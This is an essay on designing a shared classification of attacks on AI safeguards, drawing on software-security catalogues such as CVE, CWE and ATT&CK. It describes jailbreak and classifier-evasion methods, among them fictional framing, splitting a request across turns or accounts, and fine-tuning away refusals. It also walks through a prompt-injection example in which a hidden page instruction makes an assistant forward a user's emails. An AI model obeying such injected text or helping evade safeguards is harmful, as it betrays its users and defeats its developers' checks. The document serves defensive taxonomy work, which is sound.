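# Building a Shared Classification of Attacks on AI Model Safeguards

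## Safeguards, attacks on them, and the catalogues security already keeps

AI developers use safeguards to try to stop their models from giving harmful help, such as instructions for a weapon or code for breaking into a company's network. People attack these safeguards to do harm, to earn a bounty or out of curiosity, and they keep finding ways through. Fable 5 had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied, yet the company concedes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust.

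But the people who find, study and repair these attacks have no agreed set of names for them. A taxonomy, a set of classes with rules for deciding which class a case belongs to, would supply one. Ordinary software security has had shared lists of this kind since the 1990s. Most proposals for AI borrow from these lists, but some don't account for the fact that the lists record different things.

### What stands between a user and a harmful answer

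A large developer puts several safeguards around a model, expecting each to fail sometimes. For Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, Anthropic lists safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes much the same safeguards for the company's Astra model. An attacker has to defeat each safeguard in a different way.

Safety training, or refusal training, works on the model itself. Developers train it on examples of requests it should decline, and reward the answers that human or AI graders prefer. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, warns in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that this changes the model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capability. Attackers therefore look for a form of the request that does not trigger a refusal. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes two ways to do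 this by hand. One is to make the training to refuse conflict with something else the model has learned, such as following instructions or staying in character. The other is to put the request in a form the model understands but seldom met in safety training, such as a less common language. Anyone who can retrain the model can sometimes undo the refusals with a few dozen harmful examples. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which still leaves about one request in twelve for other safeguards to catch.

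Classifiers are separate AI systems, usually smaller ones, that check what goes into the model and what comes out, and block the exchange if it looks dangerous. Some are general language models instructed to look for harm, and others are trained only for this job. Probes, the kind that needs the least compute, read the model's internal activations instead of its text. All classifiers sometimes flag harmless content and miss harmful content, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the slow work of tuning them to avoid both errors. An attacker can exploit the misses by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking steps, or by spreading the steps over several accounts.

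Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. This complicates classification because an attacker can get past the classifier and obtain only material that the developer has little objection to releasing. People disagree about whether that counts as a jailbreak, and about much else in the word's meaning. Within days of Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it and Anthropic denied the claim, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

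Access controls determine which version of a model each user gets. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it assesses as higher risk. An attacker can get around access controls by lying about who they are, opening new accounts or using someone else's, and the prompt itself can be ordinary. The same answer can therefore be a breach in one account and normal service in another, so a record of an attack needs to include what the account was allowed to do.

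Monitoring comes later, when developers search the logs they keep for patterns that no single exchange would show. In some cases, human reviewers also read what the automated systems flag. The harmful answer may already have gone out by then, but the developer can still ban the account and learn what to repair. Attackers defeat monitoring by staying unnoticed for long enough, or by not caring whether they lose the account.

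A tester's claim to have "jailbroken the model" is ambiguous. The tester may have got past only the refusal training, on a test version with the classifiers switched off, or past every safeguard that acts in real time.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, with which a user gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to get into his neighbour's email account, and it refuses. He asks again, this time for a thriller scene with accurate technical details, and the chatbot supplies them. The man is both the user and the attacker, and his neighbour is the person at risk.

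Prompt injection hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page, to turn the model against its user or its operator (the business running the product). For example, a woman asks her AI assistant to summarise a web page in which the page's owner has hidden an instruction for any AI system reading it to forward the user's recent emails to an outside address. The assistant forwards them, harming the woman even though she typed nothing unusual.

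People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, because in both cases somebody's words make a model misbehave. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), who coined "prompt injection", wrote a post explaining that the two are different. He had named it after SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which a visitor types database commands into a form and the site runs them because it has pasted the visitor's text into a command of its own. Language models have the same underlying problem, since they receive instructions and data through one channel. But not everyone has heard of SQL injection, and Willison later concluded that people who meet a new term guess what it means. The obvious guess is that prompt injection means putting a bad prompt into a chatbot.

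Official documents have the same problem. When NIST published an earlier edition of its taxonomy, Willison complained that it misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The 2025 edition instead places jailbreaks in a broader class, the "direct prompting attack", which covers any attack the system's primary user makes through queries. This is better, but the definitions still overlap, because NIST defines a jailbreak by its aim of getting around restrictions on a model's outputs, and prompt injection by its mechanism of exploiting the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party. A user who overrides the operator's instructions to obtain forbidden output meets both definitions, and NIST gives nearly that case as an example. Its list of countermeasures also uses "direct prompt injection" where, going by the definitions, a reader would expect "jailbreak".

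A more workable test is to ask who supplied the hostile text and whom it was aimed at. An attack is a jailbreak if the user supplied the text to get past the safeguards, even if it arrives in an uploaded file. It is a prompt injection if an outsider planted the text in something the model would read, to turn the model against the people it works for, even if the wording matches a famous jailbreak.

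Neither term covers every attack on safeguards. An attacker can also defeat a safeguard without any clever input, by retraining a model until it stops refusing or by using a false identity. Both methods belong in a classification of attacks on safeguards. Stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and poisoning its training data (planting harmful examples for it to learn from) are serious problems, but they fall outside the classification because they have different defenders and remedies. Several existing catalogues, including NIST's, cover them anyway, so anyone comparing catalogues has to deal with them. Poisoning can also overlap with attacks on safeguards, since NIST notes that poisoned data can plant a trigger phrase that later works as a universal jailbreak.

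### Method, flaw, product, incident, harm

Catalogues confuse two kinds of attack, but the bigger problem is that they also list attacks alongside things that are not attacks. Five things need to be kept separate, and a software case illustrates the differences between them. In December 2021, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a security flaw in Log4j, a free component that a great many programs used to write their logs.

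- The attack method was to send a server some text that it would log.
- The flaw was that the component treated certain logged text as an instruction to fetch and run code.
- The vulnerable product was Log4j, in particular versions.
- One incident was a break-in at the Belgian defence ministry that same month.
- The harm there was several days of disrupted work.

Each of these can change while the others stay the same. The same method works against other products, and most servers that were vulnerable never had an incident. This is partly why security people keep separate reference systems, four of which matter for AI.

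CVE, or Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is a register of vulnerabilities in the strict sense, meaning particular flaws in particular products. The American non-profit MITRE has run it since 1999 with US government funding. The flaw known as Log4Shell, for example, is listed as CVE-2021-44228, so vendors, journalists and scanning tools can all use that number to identify the same flaw.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), also from MITRE, lists weaknesses, or kinds of flaw that can open a system to attack, regardless of the product they appear in. Log4Shell falls under several entries, including one for rebuilding program objects from data supplied by an outsider. A programmer who has never used Log4j can still learn from that entry what to avoid.

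ATT&CK is MITRE's catalogue of attacker behaviour. Its basic unit is the technique, a general method of attack that isn't tied to a particular incident or vulnerability. It groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's immediate goals. For example, someone who used Log4Shell to enter a network was using the technique "Exploit Public-Facing Application" under the tactic "Initial Access".

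The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a formula for scoring the severity of vulnerabilities. FIRST, the international association of incident response teams, maintains it. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions about a vulnerability, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network and how much damage a successful attack would do, and the formula gives a score from 0 to 10. Log4Shell scored 10. Anthropic cites CVSS as the kind of agreed standard that does not yet exist for jailbreaks.

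ATT&CK cites real intrusions as examples, but none of the four is a register of incidents or tallies the harm they caused. A CVSS score reflects what a flaw could allow an attacker to do.

AI security has mostly not separated weaknesses from the methods used to exploit them. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about dangers to their models. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page sets out three categories, the first being "vulnerabilities, weaknesses, and exploitable flaws". Its examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, which are methods rather than flaws. The page lists "attack vectors" under a different category, threats. A firm with a new jailbreak to report could reasonably file it under either category, and a colleague looking for it later would have to search both.

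A ranking of attack methods can also be confused with a record of events. In August, OWASP (2026), a non-profit that publishes lists of the leading security risks, released a new edition of its list for applications built on language models. Prompt injection came first again, although *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, in Infosecurity Magazine, described the number of recorded incidents as relatively low. A method can rank first even when few incidents are recorded. A good result for one product would not change the entry for prompt injection in a shared classification either. Willison (2026) quotes a test, commissioned by Anthropic from the firm Trajectory Labs, in which all 720 attempts at prompt injection across 72 scenarios failed against three Claude models. Willison would love to believe the problem is solved for users of Anthropic's coding tool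 but is not yet persuaded. Even if it is solved, the finding would belong in a record about those models in that tool.

Software vulnerability catalogues only partly fit attacks on AI safeguards. A CVE entry ties a flaw to named products, and the usual next step is a patch. Some jailbreaks work on models from several companies, so there may be no single product to name, and Anthropic notes that software vulnerabilities are generally more straightforward to find and patch than jailbreaks. The distinction between a method and the flaw it uses applies much better to AI safeguards, and confusing the two causes practical problems.

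### One attack under three names

The following case is invented, companies and all, though researchers really do give one attack different names in different papers.

In February a university group publishes a paper on what it calls "narrative decomposition". The attacker splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, asks for them over a long conversation, and has the model put them together at the end. The group tests models from three companies and reports that the method often works on all of them, and that it works just as well when the pieces arrive in uploaded documents.

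In June a freelance tester who has not read the paper finds the same attack by chance in a chatbot made by a company called Alder. The company's bug report form has a menu of attack types. The nearest choice is "prompt injection", so the tester picks that, types "filter bypass using multi-part questions" as the title, and attaches one conversation. The report goes to the team that handles hostile web pages. Three weeks later, somebody there notices that no web page is involved and forwards the report.

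An Alder engineer reproduces the attack, pays the bounty and trains the input classifier on a few hundred conversations resembling the tester's. The company records the change as "split-question rule". The retrained classifier catches the attack in typed questions but not in uploaded documents, because the engineer has no reason to search for "narrative decomposition" and so never learns of that variant.

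In September a second company, Birch, finds the paper and asks Alder whether it has seen narrative decomposition in use. Someone at Alder searches the records for the phrase, finds nothing, and truthfully answers no. A month later another tester reports the document variant under a fourth name to Alder, which pays a second bounty for it. By the end of the year, an analyst tallying new attacks on chatbots has counted this one three or four times.

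A shared, numbered entry would have prevented much of this. The menu could have listed it, the engineer could have followed it to the paper, and Birch could have asked about the number. Someone would still have had to judge whether the tester's attack and the paper's were the same technique, and people can disagree about that in good faith.

Recording the flaw separately from the method would also have helped. The method is to split a request into pieces, which exploits a flaw in Alder's classifier: it scores each message by itself. Alder's engineer had a name only for the method, and so built a filter against one version of it. An entry for the flaw would have pointed to a different repair, a classifier that reads the whole conversation, including uploaded documents.

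## Deciding who will use the classification and what it must do for them

Everyone in the Alder case would have benefited from a shared name for the attack, but for different reasons. The tester had to pick an option from a menu, the engineer had to work out what to repair, and the analyst was trying to count. A scheme that suits one of these people can be nearly useless to another, so anyone building a taxonomy has to decide who it is for before deciding what goes in it.

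### Five users and their decisions

| User | Decision | What the class has to tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Red team (testers who attack a model to find its holes before others do) | What to try next in the time available | Which kinds of attack nobody has yet tried on this model |
| Filter engineer | What to build or retrain | What a safeguard would have to see to catch the attack |
| Triage team | Who should get an incoming report, and whether it is new | Which team owns the problem, and which earlier reports match |
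| Benchmark author | Which attacks to put in a test set | What other attacks a sampled attack stands for |
| Regulator | Whether one developer's safeguards hold up better than another's | Whether both developers faced the same kinds of attack |

A red team benefits from fine distinctions because each one suggests another attack to try, while a triage team needs a few classes that are hard to confuse so that it can sort many reports quickly. Trusted Introducer's *Incident Classification Taxonomy*, a scheme for teams that respond to security incidents, strongly advises organisations to use only the main categories when they exchange information, because subcategories would cause confusion. Even for internal use, it questions whether finer sorting is worth the extra analysis.

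A filter engineer cares more about what puts two attacks in the same class. To a red team, hiding a request in a thriller and hiding it in a poem are separate tricks. An engineer whose classifier reads the model's answers may be able to treat them as one, because both produce the same forbidden answer. Conversely, an attacker may see splitting a request across one conversation and splitting it across five accounts as the same idea, but the engineer can catch the first by reading the whole conversation and the second only by linking accounts.

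*Towards a Taxonomy of Intrusion Detection Systems and Attacks* (Alessandri, Cachin and colleagues, 2001) offers a classification for people in the engineer's position. It describes attacks by the features a detection system would need to catch them, so an engineer can assess whether a given detector is capable of catching a given attack before anyone has written a rule for it. *SoK* (2026), a survey that sorts multi-turn jailbreaks by the attacker's intent, shows the drawbacks of classifying by intent. Methods with the same intent label can work quite differently, and two of its classes call for defences that analyse several sessions together.

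Benchmark authors need classes they can sample attacks from. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses twelve known attacks, chosen to cover the categories of a taxonomy but not every variant. The attacks were applied to 264 prompts and tested on eight open-weight models. Across the eleven attacks in the final analysis, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one. How well this result generalizes to other jailbreaks depends on whether attacks in the same class behave alike. The benchmark leaves out multi-turn attacks, so a company with Alder's flaw, a classifier that scores each message by itself, could still do well on it.

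Maple and colleagues keep the attacks secret, partly so that developers can't tune their models to the test. That is sensible for a benchmark, but it makes the results less useful to the filter engineer. Role-play and template attacks were among the most effective, and an engineer who learns that a model did badly on them has little more than the class name to work from.

When regulators compare models, the number of classes for each kind of attack can determine which model looks safer. Suppose that role-play attacks succeed against Alder's model 10% of the time and encoded requests succeed 50% of the time, while the rates for Birch's model are 50% and 10%. A tester tries one attack from each class of a scheme that has eight classes for role-play and two for encoding. The average success rate is 18% against Alder's model and 42% against Birch's, so Alder's looks much safer. If the scheme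 had two classes for role-play and eight for encoding, Birch's would look safer by the same margin. A regulator therefore wants stable classes and publicly justified weights for averaging them, whereas a red team would be happy to add new classes often.

Two developers' results for the same attack class aren't comparable if one developer assumed a novice attacker and the other a well-funded group. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that developers often leave such assumptions unstated, and proposes that they specify six attributes of the attacker before testing, including technical skill, money and time. A record should include these attributes alongside the attack class, since a novice and a well-funded group can use the same attack.

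No single set of classes will give all five groups what they want. A taxonomy meant for defence should probably put the filter engineer's needs first. A red team can list its own variants under each of the engineer's classes, and a triage team can group those classes into broader ones, but an engineer who has only the label "role-play" can't tell from it what a filter needs to detect. Groups with very different jobs can also agree on terms for the cases they hand to each other and keep their own terms for the rest. ENISA's *Reference Incident Classification Taxonomy* (2018), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, mentions a common taxonomy that incident response teams and police forces developed to make cooperation simpler.

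### The classic requirements

Computer security people were arguing about what makes a good taxonomy long before anyone jailbroke a chatbot. The best-known list of requirements appears in Howard and Longstaff (1998), in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, who credit it to a 1994 book by Edward Amoroso. They ask for classes that are:

- **mutually exclusive**, so that a case in one class cannot also be in another;
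- **exhaustive**, so that the classes together cover every possible case;
- **unambiguous**, with definitions precise enough to leave no doubt about where a case goes;
- **repeatable**, so that different people classifying the same case get the same result;
- **accepted**, meaning logical and intuitive enough for people to approve of them generally;
- **useful**, in that they give insight into the field.

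"Unambiguous" and "repeatable" sound like the same thing. The difference is that an author can believe the definitions are clear, while only a trial with other people can show that they produce the same answers. (Researchers measure this as coder agreement.)

Howard and Longstaff used the list to judge earlier schemes, and their verdicts show how the requirements conflict. One scheme was a plain list of 24 terms, including "virus" and "logic bomb". The terms overlap, since a virus can contain a logic bomb, and real attackers use several methods. Another scheme sorted attacks by result into corruption, leakage and denial of service. Many attacks fit exactly one of those categories, but knowing that an attack was "leakage" isn't very informative. Making classes very broad is an easy way to make them exclusive, but it also makes them less useful. A third scheme had eight categories drawn from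 actual cases. It covered the cases well, but Amoroso found the categories less intuitive and harder to remember than a simple set of three. Howard and Longstaff accept that any taxonomy will fall short somewhere, because it only approximates reality.

Categories of jailbreaks can overlap in the same way. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts attacks by which of three shortcomings in a model's training they exploit, then adds a fourth class, "mixed attacks", for those that combine at least two. The fourth class lets each attack be assigned to a single class, but a defender who is told only that an attack is "mixed" doesn't know which shortcomings to work on.

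Lindqvist and Jonsson (1997), in *How to systematically classify computer security intrusions*, partly solve this problem by classifying an intrusion's technique and its result separately, in what they call dimensions. A case can then be both a password theft and a data leak, with one label in each dimension, so nobody has to decide which it "really" is. An attack that uses two techniques still needs two labels in the same dimension. Lindqvist and Jonsson also state that they take the viewpoint of the system's owner, whereas earlier schemes suited developers and vendors.

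### One flaw in four classes

The choice of viewpoint matters a great deal. In *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, Bishop and Bailey (1996) wanted each security flaw to have a single place in a classification, just as biology always puts two animals of the same species in the same groups. They applied three existing schemes to two real flaws and showed that each flaw could go in more than one place under every scheme.

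One of the flaws was in xterm, a program that opens a terminal window on Unix computers. Xterm could save a log of the session to a file the user named. Because it ran with the highest privileges, it checked whether the user had permission to write to that file before opening it. In the short gap between the check and the opening, an attacker could make the name point to a different file, such as the system's password file, and xterm would write to that instead.

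Under a scheme from the 1970s called Protection Analysis, the flaw belongs in any of four classes:

- For the xterm process it is an *improper change*, because the name meant one file at the check and another at the opening.
- For the attacker's process it is an *improper deletion*, because the attacker could remove the link between the name and the original file.
- For the operating system it is *improper indivisibility*, because checking and opening should have been a single step that nothing could interrupt.
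- At a higher level of abstraction, the operating system sees only a directory that programs read and write. There the flaw is *improper sequencing*, because one program changed the directory while another was still relying on it.

None of these answers is a mistake. Two careful people could apply the scheme's definitions correctly and still disagree, and better training wouldn't help them agree.

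This problem most affects the requirements that classes be exclusive, unambiguous and repeatable. No scheme of this kind can meet them as they stand, but they become achievable if the scheme states a viewpoint and a level of abstraction and keeps to them. That removes only one cause of disagreement. Exhaustiveness is unaffected, since the flaw had a class from every viewpoint. Usefulness is also unaffected, provided the scheme specifies its intended user. The programmer who maintains xterm can act on the class "improper change". "Improper indivisibility" is more useful to the people who write the operating system, because they can supply a combined operation that every program can use. The best class depends on whose code the reader can change, so the user has to be identified before the viewpoint is chosen. Acceptance is harder to judge, but people will presumably resist a scheme that describes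 every problem from somebody else's viewpoint.

Bishop and Bailey went on to suggest how to build a more precise taxonomy, but their own aims may be part of the difficulty. They wanted one taxonomy to serve three kinds of users that approach flaws differently: designers trying to anticipate them, people trying to find and eliminate them, and monitoring software that detects attempts to exploit them.

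### A method that starts from a purpose

Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, give a procedure for deciding who a classification is for. They had surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies and judged that nearly a third relied on the researchers' intuition. Their method is now the usual one in information systems research, and nothing in it is specific to that field.

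They define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions D₁ to Dₙ. Each dimension has at least two possible values, which they call characteristics, and every object has exactly one value in each dimension. The values therefore have to be mutually exclusive and exhaustive only within each dimension, not across the whole taxonomy.

The builder first identifies the users and what they want to do. These determine the *meta-characteristic*, the one broad property from which every dimension has to follow. The builder then sets the conditions for stopping and works in rounds, each of which can start from cases or from theory. In a round that starts from cases, the builder collects some real ones, looks for what they share and groups the results into dimensions. In a round that starts from theory, the builder thinks up dimensions and checks whether real cases fit them. Builders with plenty of cases and little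 understanding should begin with cases, and those with good understanding and few cases should begin with theory.

For the filter engineer, the meta-characteristic might be "what a safeguard must examine to catch the attack". The first round might cover three attacks: a request disguised as fiction, a request split over a long conversation, and one split over several accounts. They differ in how much a safeguard has to examine, so the engineer creates a dimension with three values: one message, one conversation, or several accounts. In the second round the engineer, remembering Alder, adds a dimension for whether the text was typed, uploaded or both. The engineer leaves out the attacker's motive because it doesn't follow from the meta-characteristic. A third round is needed because the second added a dimension.

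Nickerson and colleagues list eight objective conditions for when to stop building a classification. The builder must have examined all the cases or a representative sample. The last round must not have added, merged or split any dimensions or values, or merged or split any cases. Every value must have at least one real case, and there must be no duplicate dimensions, values or combinations. A combination of values may still have no cases, which is useful to a red team looking for new attacks to try.

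Five further conditions require judgement. The taxonomy should be concise, robust (able to tell cases apart), comprehensive, extendible and explanatory. These conditions can conflict too. For example, one way to handle attacks that combine methods is to give each method its own yes-or-no dimension, so that every attack has exactly one value in each. But twenty methods would then need twenty dimensions, and Nickerson and colleagues suggest a limit of seven, plus or minus two.

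The choice of meta-characteristic largely determines the resulting classification. *A Failure Mode Taxonomy and Severity Model for Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2026) uses the method to classify failures in programs that run on a blockchain. Its meta-characteristic is the failure's observable impact, and it deliberately sets aside the defect behind the failure. That should suit someone monitoring the programs for failures better than a programmer looking for the line to fix.

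Following the method doesn't guarantee a good taxonomy. Nickerson and colleagues say that their conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and that the only sufficient one they can offer is that other people use the taxonomy, which they admit is circular. In *An Update for Taxonomy Designers*, Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2021) looked at how researchers had applied the method since. Of 164 articles about taxonomies, only 56 evaluated one, most often by illustrating it with real-world examples. Among the 160 that built a taxonomy, 77% used the method, but only 53% stated a clear meta-characteristic and 48% stated their stopping conditions. A citation of Nickerson is therefore weak evidence of quality. Kundisch and colleagues make naming the users and naming the purpose separate steps at the start, and ask builders to choose their evaluation goals before building.

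### Questions a taxonomy for defence has to pass

The most important test is whether a defender would act differently on learning that an attack belonged to one class rather than a neighbouring one. If not, the builder should merge the two classes, because separating them takes effort and causes arguments without improving defence. The other questions matter mainly because a class can't guide anyone's actions if people can't reliably assign attacks to it.

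1. **Does knowing the class change what a defender does?** The scheme fails if defenders would build, test and repair the same things without it.
2. **Does it name its users and the decision each will make with it?** "Researchers and practitioners" is a fail.
3. **Does it keep to one viewpoint and one level of abstraction within each dimension?** It fails if it files one attack by what the attacker typed and the next by what the classifier missed.
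4. **Do people outside the project, with only the written rules, put the same attack in the same class?** The authors' agreement with each other doesn't count.
5. **Does it have a rule for attacks that combine methods?** A "mixed" class that hides the ingredients is a fail.
6. **Does every known attack within its scope have a place other than "other"?**
7. **Can its maintainers add a class without changing what the old labels mean?** If they can't, nobody will be able to compare this year's figures with last year's.
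8. **Has anyone outside the project used it to make a real decision?** Every new scheme fails this one at first, and its authors should admit that when they publish.

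## How ATT&CK chose its level of detail and won users

ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacker behaviour, easily passes the last of these tests, because people who had no part in building it use it to decide what to detect and what to test. They also use it to decide what to buy, which is less wise. Much of its success comes from the level of detail in its entries, which suits both the people who imitate attackers and the people who try to catch them. MITRE did not get that level right at first. It has reorganised the catalogue more than once, and a change in April 2026 left security teams with a lot of relabelling.

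### An exercise on MITRE's own network

In 2010 MITRE set up FMX, a research environment inside a live section of its corporate network, where researchers could test ways of spotting intruders. They assumed an intruder had already got in and wanted to know whether anyone would notice what the intruder did next. In periodic exercises, one team imitated real hacking groups while others searched the monitoring data for signs of the intrusion.

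Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) write in *MITRE ATT&CK*, the catalogue's design paper, that the project mainly measured its success by asking, "How well are we doing at detecting documented adversary behavior?" Answering this required a list of the documented behaviour. MITRE drew up the first version for Windows networks in September 2013 and released it publicly in May 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics.

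The attackers picked techniques from this list to write their scenarios, and the defenders used it to track the progress of their detection methods. Strom and colleagues say this double use made ATT&CK a driving force in the FMX research. Sharing the list probably also improved its entries, because attackers can't act out a technique that is too vague and defenders have no use for a distinction they can't observe.

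MITRE extended ATT&CK to Mac and Linux computers and mobile phones in 2017, cloud services in 2019 and industrial control systems in 2020. The largest part, called Enterprise, covers ordinary company networks and cloud services.

No one has a full count of ATT&CK's users. MITRE (2026), which is not a neutral source, describes them as ranging from small organisations to the top ten Fortune 500 companies. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence. It studied products that watch a company's computers for signs of intrusion. These products label nearly every detection rule with ATT&CK techniques, and at least 19 security vendors have used ATT&CK in their advertising. The paper also cites a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals said they used ATT&CK to judge how well their security products worked.

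ATT&CK's contributors are another sign of wide use, since people don't usually do unpaid work on a catalogue they don't use. The April 2026 edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists about sixty, including staff from three banks, a health insurer and the American and South Korean cybersecurity agencies.

### The attacker's view, real cases and a middle level

Strom and colleagues name three principles behind ATT&CK. The first is to describe everything from the attacker's perspective. A defender often gets an alert with almost no context, such as a notice that a program has changed a setting. If the catalogue links that action to the goals it could serve, the defender can work out what the attacker may be trying to do and what might come next.

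MITRE names techniques from the attacker's side, which looks like the wrong choice for anyone who wants to put the filter engineer first, but it also uses defenders' needs to help decide where one technique stops and the next begins. Each entry also has fields for detection, for mitigation (ways to prevent the technique or reduce its effect) and for the data that would reveal it. A defender who monitors running programs can therefore look up every technique that this monitoring might catch.

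The second principle is to rely on evidence of real use. Most entries come from public reports of intrusions by well-organised groups, and ATT&CK leaves out techniques that are too difficult or unrewarding for anyone to use. Each entry lists procedures, which are the specific ways particular attackers carried out the technique. In one of MITRE's examples, the hacking group APT28 uses the Windows tool PowerShell to get into a running system process and copy passwords from its memory.

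MITRE allows exceptions to its evidence rule. The vast majority of discovered incidents never become public, so it also accepts behaviour that people have reported privately, and behaviour that is probably in use but rarely reported. It accepts published red-team research on methods that no real attacker is known to have used, if the method seems useful and attackers seem likely to adopt it. These exceptions make sense because criminals also learn from conference talks, but an ATT&CK entry therefore doesn't prove that anyone has used the technique in a real attack.

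The third principle is a middle level of abstraction. Models such as Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, which divides an intrusion into a few broad phases, are more abstract than ATT&CK. They help people understand an attack as a whole but don't identify the individual actions a defender could look for. Databases of exploits and malicious programs are much more specific than ATT&CK, but they contain far too many items to plan around, and a defender can do little with them beyond scanning, patching quickly and blocking known files.

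ATT&CK's techniques sit in between. One technique under the tactic "Persistence", which means keeping a foothold in the network, is "Scheduled Task/Job", where an attacker uses the computer's own scheduler to run a malicious program repeatedly. The technique covers many attackers and many different programs, but it is specific enough that a defender knows to watch the scheduler.

Unfortunately, "middle" is not a measurement. Strom and colleagues admit that building the catalogue is as much an art as a science.

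### Why SQL injection has no entry of its own

When somebody reports behaviour that ATT&CK doesn't list, MITRE can create a new technique, add a more specific entry under an existing one, or expand an existing description. Strom and colleagues give six factors for telling techniques apart and work through two examples. The first is process injection, which forces a legitimate running program to execute the attacker's code. The second is SQL injection, the attack on website databases that gave prompt injection its name. The table lists their main observations by factor.

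| Factor | Question | Process injection | SQL injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | What does it achieve? | Hides the attacker's code, and may gain the other program's permissions | Usually gets the attacker into a public-facing server |
| Actions | How does an attacker do it? | Opens a harmless running program, loads code into it and makes it run | Sends malformed input, usually with an automated tool |
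| Use | Who uses it, and do they use it differently? | Many groups, in several variations | Attackers use it on public-facing servers, with few reports of use inside networks |
| Requirements | What does it need or affect? | Ordinary functions of the operating system | A badly written web application |
| Detection | What must a defender monitor? | Running programs and their dealings with each other, in real time | Network traffic, and the logs of the website and database |
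| Mitigations | What would prevent it? | Little, because legitimate software does the same thing | Secure programming |

MITRE made process injection its own technique because its variations all load code into a running program, which distinguishes them from other ways of hiding or gaining permissions. Related methods start a new program instead, which gives defenders different chances to catch them. MITRE put the technique under two tactics, evading defences and gaining higher permissions, and decided to list the variations beneath it.

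ATT&CK has no separate entry for SQL injection, even though it is one of the most common flaws in web applications. MITRE added it as a detail to "Exploit Public-Facing Application", the same technique that covers a break-in through Log4Shell. To someone guarding a network, both are cases of an attacker getting in through a flaw in an exposed program, and the variations of SQL injection don't differ much in how defenders detect or prevent them. A programmer would find this grouping nearly useless, because the repair for SQL injection has little to do with the repair for Log4Shell. MITRE refers programmers to CWE and similar lists for the details.

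A method can be extremely common and still not deserve its own entry in a catalogue like ATT&CK. ATT&CK can also give the same action two entries when the attacker's objective differs. Deleting files to hide an intrusion falls under "Indicator Removal on Host", and deleting them to cause damage falls under "Data Destruction".

The six factors alone don't determine where to draw the lines. Strom and colleagues don't weight them or explain what to do when, say, two methods call for the same detection but different mitigations. They add some questions to help, including whether defenders would think of the two behaviours as one thing and whether a red team would. These are good questions, but answering them takes judgement, and another group of curators could reasonably draw some of the lines elsewhere.

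### Too many techniques of uneven size

By April 2019 Enterprise had 244 techniques under 12 tactics. Later that year a post on the security company Tripwire's blog praised ATT&CK's philosophy but complained that the entries were uneven. "Masquerading" was a single technique, although it covered an enormous variety of ways to disguise a malicious file. Spearphishing, which means sending a deceptive message to a chosen victim, was split into three techniques, for messages that carried an attachment, carried a link or came through an outside service. PowerShell had its own technique alongside a general one for scripting, even though using PowerShell is a kind of scripting.

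The Tripwire post took this as a sign that MITRE was admitting techniques on ad hoc principles. It preferred organising the techniques better to admitting fewer of them. Uneven entries distort comparisons when people score products by counting the techniques they catch. A product that caught all three kinds of spearphishing scored three points, while one that caught dozens of disguises scored one.

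MITRE acknowledged the problem and added a layer of sub-techniques in 2020. For example, "OS Credential Dumping", which means copying stored passwords out of an operating system, has a sub-technique for each of several places where systems keep them. MITRE could now move a narrow technique under a broader one, and describe variations of a broad technique without lengthening the main list. By April 2022, Enterprise was down to 191 techniques.

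The new layer came with rules that anyone designing a two-level scheme could borrow:

- **A sub-technique has only one parent.** MITRE admits that a few would have made sense under several, but thought the links would become too hard to maintain.
- **A sub-technique need not serve every tactic its parent serves.** In 2020 process injection counted both as evading defences and as gaining permissions, but one of its sub-techniques counted only as evasion.
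- **A technique can have no sub-techniques.** MITRE would have liked a uniform structure, but some techniques had no natural divisions.
- **An analyst maps a procedure to one level only.** If a report is detailed enough, the procedure goes under the sub-technique. If not, it goes under the technique.

The last rule is especially useful because incident reports are often vague. An analyst who knows that passwords were stolen from the operating system, but not from which part, can record just that. If the only classes were very fine ones, the analyst would have to guess which one applied.

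### Splitting Defense Evasion

MITRE revises tactics less often than techniques because attackers' goals are fairly stable. It originally treated gathering data and removing it from the network as one tactic, but later separated them because they happen at different times and defenders can detect them in different places. In 2019 it added "Impact", for attacks such as ransomware that disrupt systems instead of stealing from them.

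"Defense Evasion" grew more unwieldy than any other tactic. In 2022 it contained 42 of the 191 Enterprise techniques, the most of any tactic. In version 19, released on April 28, 2026, MITRE retired it and divided its techniques mainly between two new tactics. MITRE defines the first, "Stealth", as an attacker trying to hide by making their actions look like normal behaviour. Giving a malicious file an innocent name is one example. The second, "Defense Impairment", covers direct interference with security systems, such as switching off monitoring software. MITRE describes the aim as breaking these systems so that defenders can't see or trust what is happening.

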